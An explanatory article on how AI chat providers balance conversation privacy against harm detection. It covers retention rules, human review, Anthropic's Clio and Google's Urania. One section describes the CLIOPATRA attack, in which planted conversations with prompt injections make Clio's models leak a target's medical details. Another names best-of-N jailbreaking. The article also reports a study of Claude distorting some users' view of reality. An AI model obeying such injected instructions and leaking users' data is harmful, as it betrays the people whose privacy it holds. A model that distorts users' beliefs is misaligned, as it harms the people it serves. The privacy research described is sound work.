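# Conversation confidentiality and human oversight of AI assistants

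## Who can read a conversation with an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program that responds in ordinary language to what a person types or says. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. The company that runs the assistant, called the provider, processes every conversation on its own computers and usually keeps a copy. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, and some of what they type is information they would otherwise share only with a doctor or lawyer, or keep to themselves.

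Confidentiality, which limits who can read a conversation, conflicts with oversight, which is the ability to notice harm and act on it. A provider that lets nobody read conversations protects the user who writes about a miscarriage, but it also misses the user who writes that he is going to hurt his ex-wife. The conflict is hardest to settle for individual-scale harm, which is serious harm that involves one person or a handful, too few to show up in usage statistics. For example, five people in danger among 500 million users are one in a hundred million.

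### What people tell chatbots

The search company DuckDuckGo ran its *Survey* of 1,944 US adults online in June 2026. Of the respondents who use AI, 32% had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 56% among self-described AI enthusiasts, and 43% among users with children at home, compared with 25% among those without. Only a quarter of respondents knew that police or courts can subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of six basic facts, including that a provider's employees can review chats and that employers can get into work accounts.

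DuckDuckGo has an interest in these results because it runs a competing chat service, Duck.ai, which it advertises as private and recommends at the end of its write-up. The stated margin of error (about 2.2 points) strictly applies only to a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers from a commercial online panel. The question about secrets is also broad enough to include harmless ones, such as plans for a surprise party. So the exact share deserves little weight. Still, it seems safe to conclude that many people confide in chatbots, since even half the reported rate would mean about one AI user in six.

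### From the screen to the server

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that her partner has taken her bank card again and she is afraid to ask for it back.

The user's phone encrypts the message before sending it, scrambling it so that only someone with the right encryption key, in effect a long secret number, can turn it back into text. Anthropic encrypts consumer conversations both on the way to its servers and in storage, and OpenAI does the same for its business customers, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. This protects conversations from a thief who taps the line or steals a disk, but not from the provider, whose systems have to turn the message back into text before the model can answer it.

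Google (2026) offers workplace customers a stronger form of encryption, called "client-side" encryption, in which the customer holds the keys and no Google employee or system can read the content. As a result, Gemini cannot read the content or help with it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is one way to let an assistant work with data that its operator cannot read. A TEE is isolated hardware that keeps the data it processes hidden from its operator and can prove which program it is running.

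Usually, software examines the woman's message before any person does. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists to look for breaches of its rules, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "self-harm" or "harmless", usually with a score for how likely each one is. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. When one of these systems finds something, it attaches a flag, an automated mark indicating that a conversation or account may involve harm or a breach of the rules. A flag on a harmless conversation, such as a crime novelist's, is a false positive. The provider's staff or contractors may then read the flagged material, a step called human review.

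### The people who may read it

At OpenAI, authorised staff and outside contractors may open a consumer's chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support or fix a fault, handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. The company logs each access. Anthropic bars its employees from accessing consumer conversations by default, except those that a user shares as feedback or that its trust and safety team, which enforces its rules, needs to see.

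Google's practice is more open. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of consumer chats to rate and correct Gemini's answers and to catch violations. If a user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting, reviewers no longer read future chats to improve answers, but they may still read them to catch violations. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before a contractor sees it. This protects the woman with the missing bank card, but a contractor who worries about her has no name to pass on unless someone else at Google can restore the link.

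Most of these grounds for reading concern misconduct, and she has broken no rule. "Abuse" in OpenAI's list presumably means abuse of the service, and Anthropic's trust and safety team reads conversations to enforce the company's usage policy. But OpenAI also reserves the right, in its *US privacy policy* (2026), to use personal data to prevent harm to the user or to others, and Google's reviewers also work to protect users and the public. So a provider could probably justify reading her message, but a system that looks for rule-breakers might not pick it out.

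Providers limit their own staff's access more tightly for business customers. Google does not let people outside the customer's organisation review the customer's content without permission. According to wording captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI employees can access data from its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, for engineering support, suspected abuse and legal compliance. Specialised contractors also have access under those terms. For ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, the software vendor Usercentrics gives a narrower list in a second-hand paraphrase: resolving incidents, recovering a user's conversations with permission, and meeting legal duties. Automated tools may still scan all of this data.

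When an employer or school manages a ChatGPT account, its administrators may be able to read, export, keep or delete the user's conversations, including prompts, uploaded files and the assistant's answers, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. On the Enterprise plan, only the workspace owner can create the credentials that grant the most sensitive of these powers. Until late May 2026, OpenAI's enterprise terms stated that within an organisation only users could view their own conversations. The replacement wording, which ConductAtlas (2026) recorded on 28 May, lets administrators view, export and delete them, though administrators may have had this access before the terms changed.

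OpenAI's guidance is less clear for the smaller Business plan. The notice on managed accounts, including what it says about export, applies to this plan, but *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that customers cannot export workspace data and that usage analytics do not let administrators read everyone's chats. An employee would be wise to assume that administrators have the broader access. A personal account opened with a work email address can also become a managed account if the employer later claims that email domain, and the administrator may then gain access to the data in it.

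OpenAI lets a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then manage some settings and receives an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern, but OpenAI does not promise the parent a transcript. Either side can end the link at any time.

Conversations can reach people outside the provider. OpenAI (2025) requires US police to present legal process identifying the account, the period and the kinds of record they want. In a lawsuit, the other side may ask for chats, as The New York Times has done with OpenAI. A provider may decide on its own to report a user to the police or another authority, which is called a referral. OpenAI's privacy policy allows referrals where the company believes that disclosure is necessary to protect users or the public. The policy also allows disclosure to a company that buys OpenAI or takes over its services in a bankruptcy.

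### How long the record lasts

Nobody can read what the provider has erased, so the retention period limits both how long users' conversations are exposed and how far back oversight can reach. For consumers, the period mostly starts when the user deletes a conversation, as in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, while Google sets a default period that the user can change. In large organisations, the customer can decide how long conversations are kept. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* gives this decision to the owner of an Enterprise workspace, and Google gives it to administrators. For API customers, the period is fixed at 30 days, both at OpenAI and in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Some API customers negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep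 prompts or responses after answering.

| Product | Provider | Ordinary conversation | After a flag or human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | OpenAI | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons, no fixed limit |
| Claude, personal | Anthropic | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
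| Gemini, personal | Google | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit; temporary chats 72 hours | Up to 3 years after human review |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI | Until the user deletes it, unless the workspace owner sets a period | Longer where law or protection from harm requires it |
| Gemini app, workplace | Google | 18 months by default, or 3 or 36 months; 72 hours with history off | No separate period |
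| OpenAI API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Longer where law or protection from harm requires it |
| Claude API | Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | OpenAI | None on eligible functions | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review |

Companies may keep records longer when a conversation has been reviewed or flagged. Google keeps a chat that a reviewer has read even if the user deletes it. Anthropic can keep a classifier's score five years longer than the conversation itself. Once the conversation is deleted, nobody can check the score against the text, so a user who was wrongly flagged loses the evidence that would clear them. Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to improve its safety models and enforce its policies, regardless of the user's choices about how their conversations are used.

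ZDR has gaps too. OpenAI grants it only on approval, some API functions store data regardless, and the customer becomes responsible for what its users do. In a contested exception, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days since June 2026, even for customers with ZDR (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026).

### Where the evidence of harm lies

How much anyone must read, and for how long the provider must keep it, depends on the traces that a given harm leaves.

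A single message is sometimes enough to identify an emergency, such as when a user writes that he has just swallowed a bottle of pills. A classifier can flag that message as it arrives, without the provider having to store anything, though it would have trouble distinguishing the message from the same sentence in a short story.

Other harms build up over one long conversation. For example, a man might start by asking about a smell in his kitchen. If the assistant agrees with him a little more at each turn, six hours later he may be certain that the neighbours are poisoning him. Few of these messages would alarm a reader on their own, so a person or program would have to read the whole conversation to notice the drift.

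The case of the woman's bank card is one where the evidence of harm is spread across several conversations. Her message on Tuesday might mean a quarrel about money. A month later she asks how long a broken wrist takes to heal, and some weeks after that she asks whether women's shelters accept cats. To connect the three messages, a provider has to link each chat to her account and keep the first until the last arrives. If she had used Gemini's temporary chats, Google would ordinarily have deleted the first after 72 hours.

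The evidence may also be spread across several accounts. For example, two pupils planning to attack a classmate might use separate accounts, one to ask about the bus he takes home and the other to ask about the knife. The provider can connect the two conversations only by comparing different people's records. This is the most intrusive kind of search, because nearly everyone whose records it compares will have done nothing wrong.

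Anthropic says it keeps data from its most capable models because it needs to see across requests. It cites espionage and extortion campaigns, as well as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. The argument is sound for those cases, which leave hundreds of similar traces. Keeping the records also makes it possible to find the two pupils' plan, but a search for large patterns could miss it because they leave only two traces.

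### Arrangements for limiting access

Providers and researchers have devised several ways to limit how much people read conversations while still allowing some harm to be noticed. In aggregate analysis, staff study many conversations at once and see only group summaries or counts. They can add differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published results. Automated screening checks individual conversations or accounts and flags some for a person to read.

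Other arrangements control what the provider's staff can read. Tiered access gives different employees different levels of detail, from counts to full conversations with users' names attached. Break-glass review is emergency access to records that are normally closed, for a stated reason, with a log and a check afterwards. Under zero data retention (ZDR), or inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the provider may have no text to read, but software can send it a safety signal, which is a short automated output such as a category and severity rating. Rules on disclosure to outsiders cover whether a provider that learns something makes a referral, alerts a family, or hands records to a court.

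## Studying use in aggregate without reading chats

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio* how the system works and how they tested it. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a short companion to the paper, compares the system to Google Trends, which shows how often people search for something but not who searched. Anthropic built it partly for privacy, but also because people send Claude millions of messages a day, more than any team could read, and some of them would distress the reader.

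### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. For its first study of general use, Anthropic drew one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude over eight days in October 2024, leaving out business customers. Staff can sample conversations directly, so that each is equally likely to be chosen, or sample Claude's answers and take the conversations they belong to. The second method is more likely to select long conversations, such as a six-hour one in which a man becomes certain that his neighbours are poisoning him.

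A model then answers a set of questions about each conversation, and each answer is called a facet. A simple program can work out some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, such as what the user wanted, a small and cheap version of Claude writes a summary of at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including the names of people and places. For the woman whose partner has taken her bank card, the summary might be "The user asked how to get a bank card back from a partner."

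Next, another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the distance between two embeddings measures how alike the conversations are. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these distances to sort the conversations into clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its conversations, and repeats until little changes. Clio may use thousands of clusters, and every conversation goes into exactly one, even if it fits none of them well.

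Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The minimum number of accounts matters because one user might have 200 conversations about the same divorce. For each remaining cluster, a larger version of Claude reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from similar conversations. The bank card conversation might end up with several hundred others under "Give advice on money disputes between partners".

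As a last check, a model reads every description and removes those that contain private information, which for Anthropic includes anything that points to a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Claude then groups the clusters under broader and broader headings until a few dozen remain at the top. Staff browse the result as a tree or a map. They see titles, descriptions and sizes, and can colour the map by a facet such as language. The process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

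### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on conversations that Claude had written, so that they already knew the topics. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, had Claude divide each into narrower ones, and generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio formed its clusters without access to the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It placed 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and was almost equally accurate in every language.

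Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs and performing dangerous medical procedures at home. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the topics. In both sets, topics averaged about a thousand conversations. The test is therefore good evidence that Clio can measure common topics, but it provides little evidence about whether Clio would notice a topic with five conversations.

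The researchers also checked individual steps by hand, which meant reading 200 real conversations, half of them flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the most harmful ones. In a separate check of 183 clusters, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

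### How private the descriptions are

For the privacy test, a model rated text on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a small group, 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community, and 3, the lowest score Anthropic accepts, means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of 5,000 real conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the model's summaries of them. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

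These results depend on the accuracy of the model that did the rating. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which they had edited to include invented names, addresses and other private details, and it classified 98% correctly. So the model can probably recognise an address accidentally included in a description. However, the tests did not include deliberate attempts to make Clio leak private information. Clio's designers did not claim a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and they considered differential privacy hard to apply to a system that writes free text.

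### What the method has found

In the 2024 sample, building web and mobile applications was the largest use of Claude, at more than 10% of conversations. Teaching and learning made up over 7%. The thousands of smaller clusters included dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about caring for elderly people.

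Later studies covered more personal topics. In 2025 Anthropic used Clio to study people who turn to Claude for emotional support and companionship, starting from about 4.5 million conversations. Users typically sounded more positive as these conversations went on, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. But the average can rise even if some conversations go badly, so the result does not rule out cases like that of the man who is growing afraid of his neighbours.

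In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases more like his. They studied 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's view of reality, distorting the user's value judgments, or leading the user to act against their own values. Anthropic estimates that roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would be about 1,150 in the sample. Severe problems of all three kinds were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. So aggregate analysis can detect a harm that builds up within a single conversation if the harm is about this common. That gives a provider a reason to change the model, but the provider still has no way to find the thousand or so people involved and check on them.

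In spring 2026, Anthropic let outsiders design studies for the first time (Anthropic, 2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. They received clusters and counts but no conversations. The Stanford group found that more than half of its sample involved people delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

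The pilot also exposed a weakness of studying conversations without reading them. If a question is badly worded, Claude may sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can open the conversations to check. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them unreliable.

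Questions about harm are especially prone to this problem. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. Claude also tends to describe clusters by their most worrying members, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure how common a harm is by counting conversations in fixed categories rather than by using the clusters.

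Clustering can also hide harm, because each conversation goes into only one cluster and Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations with Claude cover several topics. If the woman spends an hour on her CV and mentions the bank card at the end, Clio may well put the conversation under job applications.

### When a cluster leads back to an account

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees who use Clio for research cannot see raw conversations or any particular customer's data. Anthropic uses a different version of Clio to enforce its rules, without the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts and read the conversations if they suspect a violation.

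The research and safety versions are partly connected. When Anthropic finds a cluster of people breaking the rules in a research run, it passes the aggregated result to its Safeguards team. The result contains no names, but the team could presumably look for the same pattern using the safety version.

Clio's safety version is good at finding groups of accounts that act together. In September 2024 it revealed a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but so many near-identical requests suggested that one operator was behind them, and Anthropic removed the accounts after investigating. Clio also led staff to accounts using the same elaborate prompt to produce sexual role-play, and to accounts reselling access to Claude. Because it groups conversations by meaning, it caught some abuse that a search for matching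 text would have missed.

Studying use in aggregate can also reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, staff clustered conversations that used the new feature to see what people were doing with it. Before that year's US election, they had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and then clustered those. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

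Clio may do more for individual users by helping staff improve the classifiers that flag single conversations or accounts. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), but the classifiers often wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also missed many translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Once staff know about such a gap, they can retrain the classifier, which may then flag a person whom Clio would never have picked out.

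Without a minimum cluster size, Clio itself would still be unable to find such a person, because the k-means algorithm groups a rare conversation with its nearest neighbours, under a title that may not mention it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". They also keep the number of clusters secret, because knowing it would help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity could pass unnoticed. Two pupils planning an attack from two accounts would almost certainly be below that level.

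### How a rare harm disappears

Aggregate analysis can miss rare harms when it uses only a sample of conversations. Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with an assistant each week, and in 40 of them someone describes being held prisoner by a relative. A random sample of 1 million conversations would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of those 40 (1 − (1 − 40/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000).

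In 24 weeks out of 25, the sample therefore contains no conversations involving the harm. In the remaining week it almost certainly contains only one, which is too few to meet the minimum cluster size. Clio either discards that conversation or absorbs it into a larger cluster, perhaps one about family arguments. Repeating the study every week for a year raises the chance of drawing at least one such conversation to about 88%. But these conversations would nearly always turn up one at a time, in different weeks, so the research version would hide them all.

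A bigger sample does not solve this. At 2024 prices, Clio could process all 1 billion conversations for about $490,000 a week, which a large provider could afford. All 40 would then be in the data, but 40 may still be below the minimum cluster size. Anthropic has not published that minimum. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) assumed it was 50 in *CLIOPATRA*, partly because the smallest cluster visible in an image Anthropic had published contained 51 conversations.

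The table applies that minimum to harms of different sizes, under the generous assumptions that each harmful conversation in the sample comes from a different account and that all of them fall into the same cluster.

| Harmful conversations per week, out of 1 billion | Average number in a sample of 1 million | Chance of at least one | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 | 4% | Practically none |
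| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | Practically none |
| 50,000 | 50 | Practically certain | About half |
| 100,000 | 100 | Practically certain | Practically certain |

With a sample this size, a harm has to appear in tens of thousands of conversations a week before the research version will reliably show it. The safety version has no minimum, so it might detect rarer harms, but only if the sample includes at least one conversation containing the harm.

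A provider could instead have a model check all 1 billion conversations for one thing, such as whether the user describes being held prisoner, and cluster only the matches. Anthropic's election monitoring used a filter of this kind. Such a filter could group all 40 conversations if the model judged them correctly, but the provider would then be screening each person's conversations individually.

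Sampling is even worse at finding harm spread over several conversations. The woman's messages about the bank card, the broken wrist and the shelter came weeks apart. If a provider sampled one conversation in a thousand, the chance of drawing all three would be one in a billion. Even then, Clio would treat them as three separate conversations. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study and does not currently support research that follows users over time.

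### The CLIOPATRA attack

The minimum cluster size resembles an older privacy rule called k-anonymity, which requires every group in published data to contain at least k people. The rule protects someone only if the other members of the group are real and independent. In March 2026 Annamalai and colleagues published CLIOPATRA, an attack in which the other members are neither real nor independent.

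The attacker plants conversations that resemble the one the target probably had, so that Clio puts them all in the same cluster. The cluster then meets the minimum size, even though the target's conversation may be the only genuine one in it. The planted conversations also contain prompt injections, which are instructions meant for the models inside Clio. If the instructions work, the model that describes the cluster includes the target's private details in the description, which the attacker then reads.

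In the main test, the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the person's medical history. The attacker also had a list of diseases the target might have, knew the minimum cluster size, could experiment with the models Clio used, and could open enough accounts to plant the conversations. The attacker had to be able to see the cluster descriptions too, either because the provider published them or an employee passed them on.

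Annamalai and colleagues rebuilt Clio from its published description and attacked this copy, not Anthropic's own system or any real user. They ran it on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, to which they added an invented target, and repeated this for 100 targets. Claude had written the targets' conversations from artificial patient records. In one, the user asks about a 47-year-old father who has a history of lung cancer and now has difficulty breathing.

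With Claude models running the rebuilt Clio, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22%, so access to Clio's output added 17 percentage points. The attack succeeded slightly more often when the researchers ran Clio on Google's Gemma models (44%) or Meta's LLaMA models (42%), and much more often on Alibaba's Qwen models (81%). Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions to work with Claude, which may explain why the attack succeeded least often with Claude.

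Whether the attacker can tell a fact from a guess matters a great deal to the person whose history leaks, so Annamalai and colleagues tested a version of the attack that answered only when it found a disease in a cluster it had planted. It answered for 17 of the 100 targets against Claude models, all correctly, and for 65 against Qwen, 98% of them correctly.

The attack's success rate against Qwen rose to close to 100% when attackers knew five symptoms, although guessing alone then reached 50%. Including more conversations in the analysis reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms and answered only when sure could name the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The attack also exposed non-medical details, recovering 56 of the secret keys pasted into 100 invented programming requests.

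Clio's final privacy check did not help against the attack. When Annamalai and colleagues ran it on 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, it rejected none. It gave the top score of 5 to more than half of them, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that the symptoms were common. This is consistent with its instructions, which include a description of a user's suicidal thoughts as an example of text that deserves a 5. Someone who already knew the target's age and symptoms might recognize whom such a description was about, even though a stranger could not. Urania, a Clio-like system that uses differential privacy, resisted the attack much better.

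How much this matters in practice depends on how a provider runs its system. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted in *Research highlight* soon after the paper appeared, noted that Anthropic takes only a sample of conversations and probably did not publish the results, so Clio might not need differential privacy. He objected that Anthropic had presented the design as private in itself, without relying on those precautions or considering planted conversations. Anthropic has since published the clusters from the three outside studies, so restricted access is no longer a general defence.

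Anthropic's August 2026 appendix discusses an outsider who plants conversations, though it does not mention CLIOPATRA by name. The company considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It announces the sampling period only after a study has finished, so the attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a cluster that met the minimum size, and pass both automated and human review.

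This is probably right for an outsider pursuing one particular person. If Clio samples one conversation in a thousand, as in the invented example, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a one in a thousand chance of being included. The argument is weaker for a small study or one restricted to a narrow subject, because the sample may include a much larger share of the relevant conversations. Anthropic's analysis also doesn't cover the company's internal use of the system, so it leaves out an employee who knows when a run will take place. Human review is also a weaker defence than it sounds, since Annamalai and colleagues made the leaked disease look like part of an ordinary request for help with a research paper.

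Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it published. They identified nobody, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project. That is reassuring about ordinary published results, but the specialists received clusters that Clio had already produced, so they could not plant conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that other providers' similar systems for analysing conversations are vulnerable too, though they have not attacked those systems. Microsoft's system for health conversations works much like Clio, using models to summarise and group the text. Google's system removes personal details and then summarises conversations to categorise them. OpenAI uses classifiers to assign labels from fixed lists and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed labels make someone's medical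 history much less likely to appear in the output, but they also make it harder to discover problems that are not on the list.

After the Imperial College test, Anthropic said it would substantially raise its minimum number of users per cluster. An attacker would then have to plant more conversations, but rare harms would also be harder to see. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the size each outside group studied, a minimum of 50 conversations hides anything rarer than about 1 in 5,000, and a minimum of 500 would hide anything rarer than 1 in 500. Anthropic found severe distortions of reality in 1 in 1,300 conversations. The sample would contain about 190 of these, too few to appear in the results if the minimum were 500.

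## Adding differential privacy

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, requires an analysis to be almost as likely to produce any given result with one person's data as without it. Its protection does not depend on who else is in the data, unlike that of a minimum cluster size, which CLIOPATRA defeats with planted conversations.

Differential privacy protects people by adding random numbers, called noise, to statistics. Suppose a provider publishes the number of conversations each week in which someone says a relative is holding them prisoner. One week the number is 40. A reader who already knows about 39 of the cases can work out that there is one more. If the provider adds noise first, so that 40 might appear as 38 or 43, the reader cannot tell whether the fortieth person wrote anything.

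### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if they are identical except that one contains a single extra record. Let M be an analysis that uses noise, and let E be any set of results it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Here Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. The formula means that adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε (epsilon) times what it was, plus a small allowance, δ (delta). A smaller ε means more privacy. The multiplier is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, 148 when ε is 5, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. δ covers rare failures and is usually tiny, such as one in a million.

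Simple counts are usually protected with Laplace noise. In the whole-number version that Google uses, each step away from zero is less likely than the last by a factor of e^ε. Adding one person changes the true count by one, so the probability of any published number changes by at most that factor. With ε = 1, the noise is zero 46% of the time and no larger than 3 in either direction 97% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the typical error is about 14. The noise does not grow with the data, so it hardly affects a count of 40,000.

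The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours, including pairs where an attacker wrote every conversation but one. Clio has no equivalent guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues argue that Clio's privacy depends mainly on the difficulty of planting enough conversations in practice.

### The privacy budget and the protected unit

Each new analysis of the same data reveals a little more. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, explain that two analyses with the same ε together guarantee only 2ε. Engineers therefore set a total, the privacy budget, and divide it among the steps. If a provider published the prisoner count every week at ε = 1, the total for anyone who wrote every week would reach 52 in a year, which leaves that person with no meaningful guarantee. Further processing of a published result uses none of the budget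 as long as nobody goes back to the data, so a model can rewrite or summarise noisy counts any number of times.

The definition does not specify what counts as a record. If each conversation is a record, a user with 200 conversations about the same divorce has a guarantee of only 200ε. An ε of 0.04 is very strict for one conversation, but for this user's 200 conversations together it becomes 8, which means that including them could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 3,000.

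Urania, Google's counterpart to Clio, protects individual conversations. In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) points out that this gives users no fixed guarantee, and proposes adding up everything a user contributes and scaling the total down if it exceeds a set limit. The drawback for oversight is that a woman who mentions her fear in 20 conversations may count for no more than a woman who mentions it once.

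### How Urania works

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds Clio's process so that everything it publishes satisfies the definition of differential privacy. The first step, which summarizes each conversation and embeds the summary, is nearly the same as Clio's.

Urania then groups the conversations with a private form of k-means, which uses noise to limit how far any single conversation can shift a cluster's centre. This step releases only the centres, because listing the conversations in each cluster would reveal something about each conversation. Within the system, Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest centre. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.

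Urania describes a cluster by sampling its conversations and having a model choose up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. It counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the keywords with the highest results. A model then writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords, without seeing any conversation or summary. This limits the effect of prompt injection, because a planted conversation can at most raise the counts of five keywords on the list at this stage.

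The list needs protection too, since it could contain somebody's name. Liu and colleagues tried taking keywords from WildChat, the public collection, which uses none of the privacy budget. They also tried taking them from the private conversations and keeping only those whose noisy count passed a threshold. With ε = 1, δ = one in a million and five keywords per conversation, their formula sets the threshold at 66. A word that appears in 66 conversations has slightly less than an even chance of making the list, and one that appears in 40 has about a 1 in 400 chance. If all 40 prisoners used the word "captive", Urania would almost certainly leave it off the list, unless it came from a public source.

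### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their own simplified copy of Clio on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They treated the copy's topics as correct and measured how many of them Urania also found. They also asked a model to choose the better of the two summaries for a sample of conversations. The ε totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

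| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics found | Model preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 91% | Not tested |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

Coverage falls faster than the number of clusters. When privacy was tightened from the weakest setting to the next, Urania lost only 11% of its clusters (from about 3,700 to 3,300) but more than a third of its coverage. At the strictest setting it produced about 300 clusters. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private clustering, which puts many centres where there are few conversations. They suspect it leaves out some types of conversation more than others, but could not tell which.

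Urania's advantage in the last column probably means little, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the summaries separately. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The copy of Clio filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which would be of little use to a safety team.

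Even the strictest setting in the table is fairly weak, because an ε of 5 allows a multiplier of 148. Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell from the summaries if one sensitive medical conversation was among 100. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. With 200 runs, a gap that small could easily be chance. Urania's ε in this test was 21, a multiplier of more than a billion, so the formal guarantee offered practically no protection. Urania's resistance to CLIOPATRA is better evidence that its design helps in practice.

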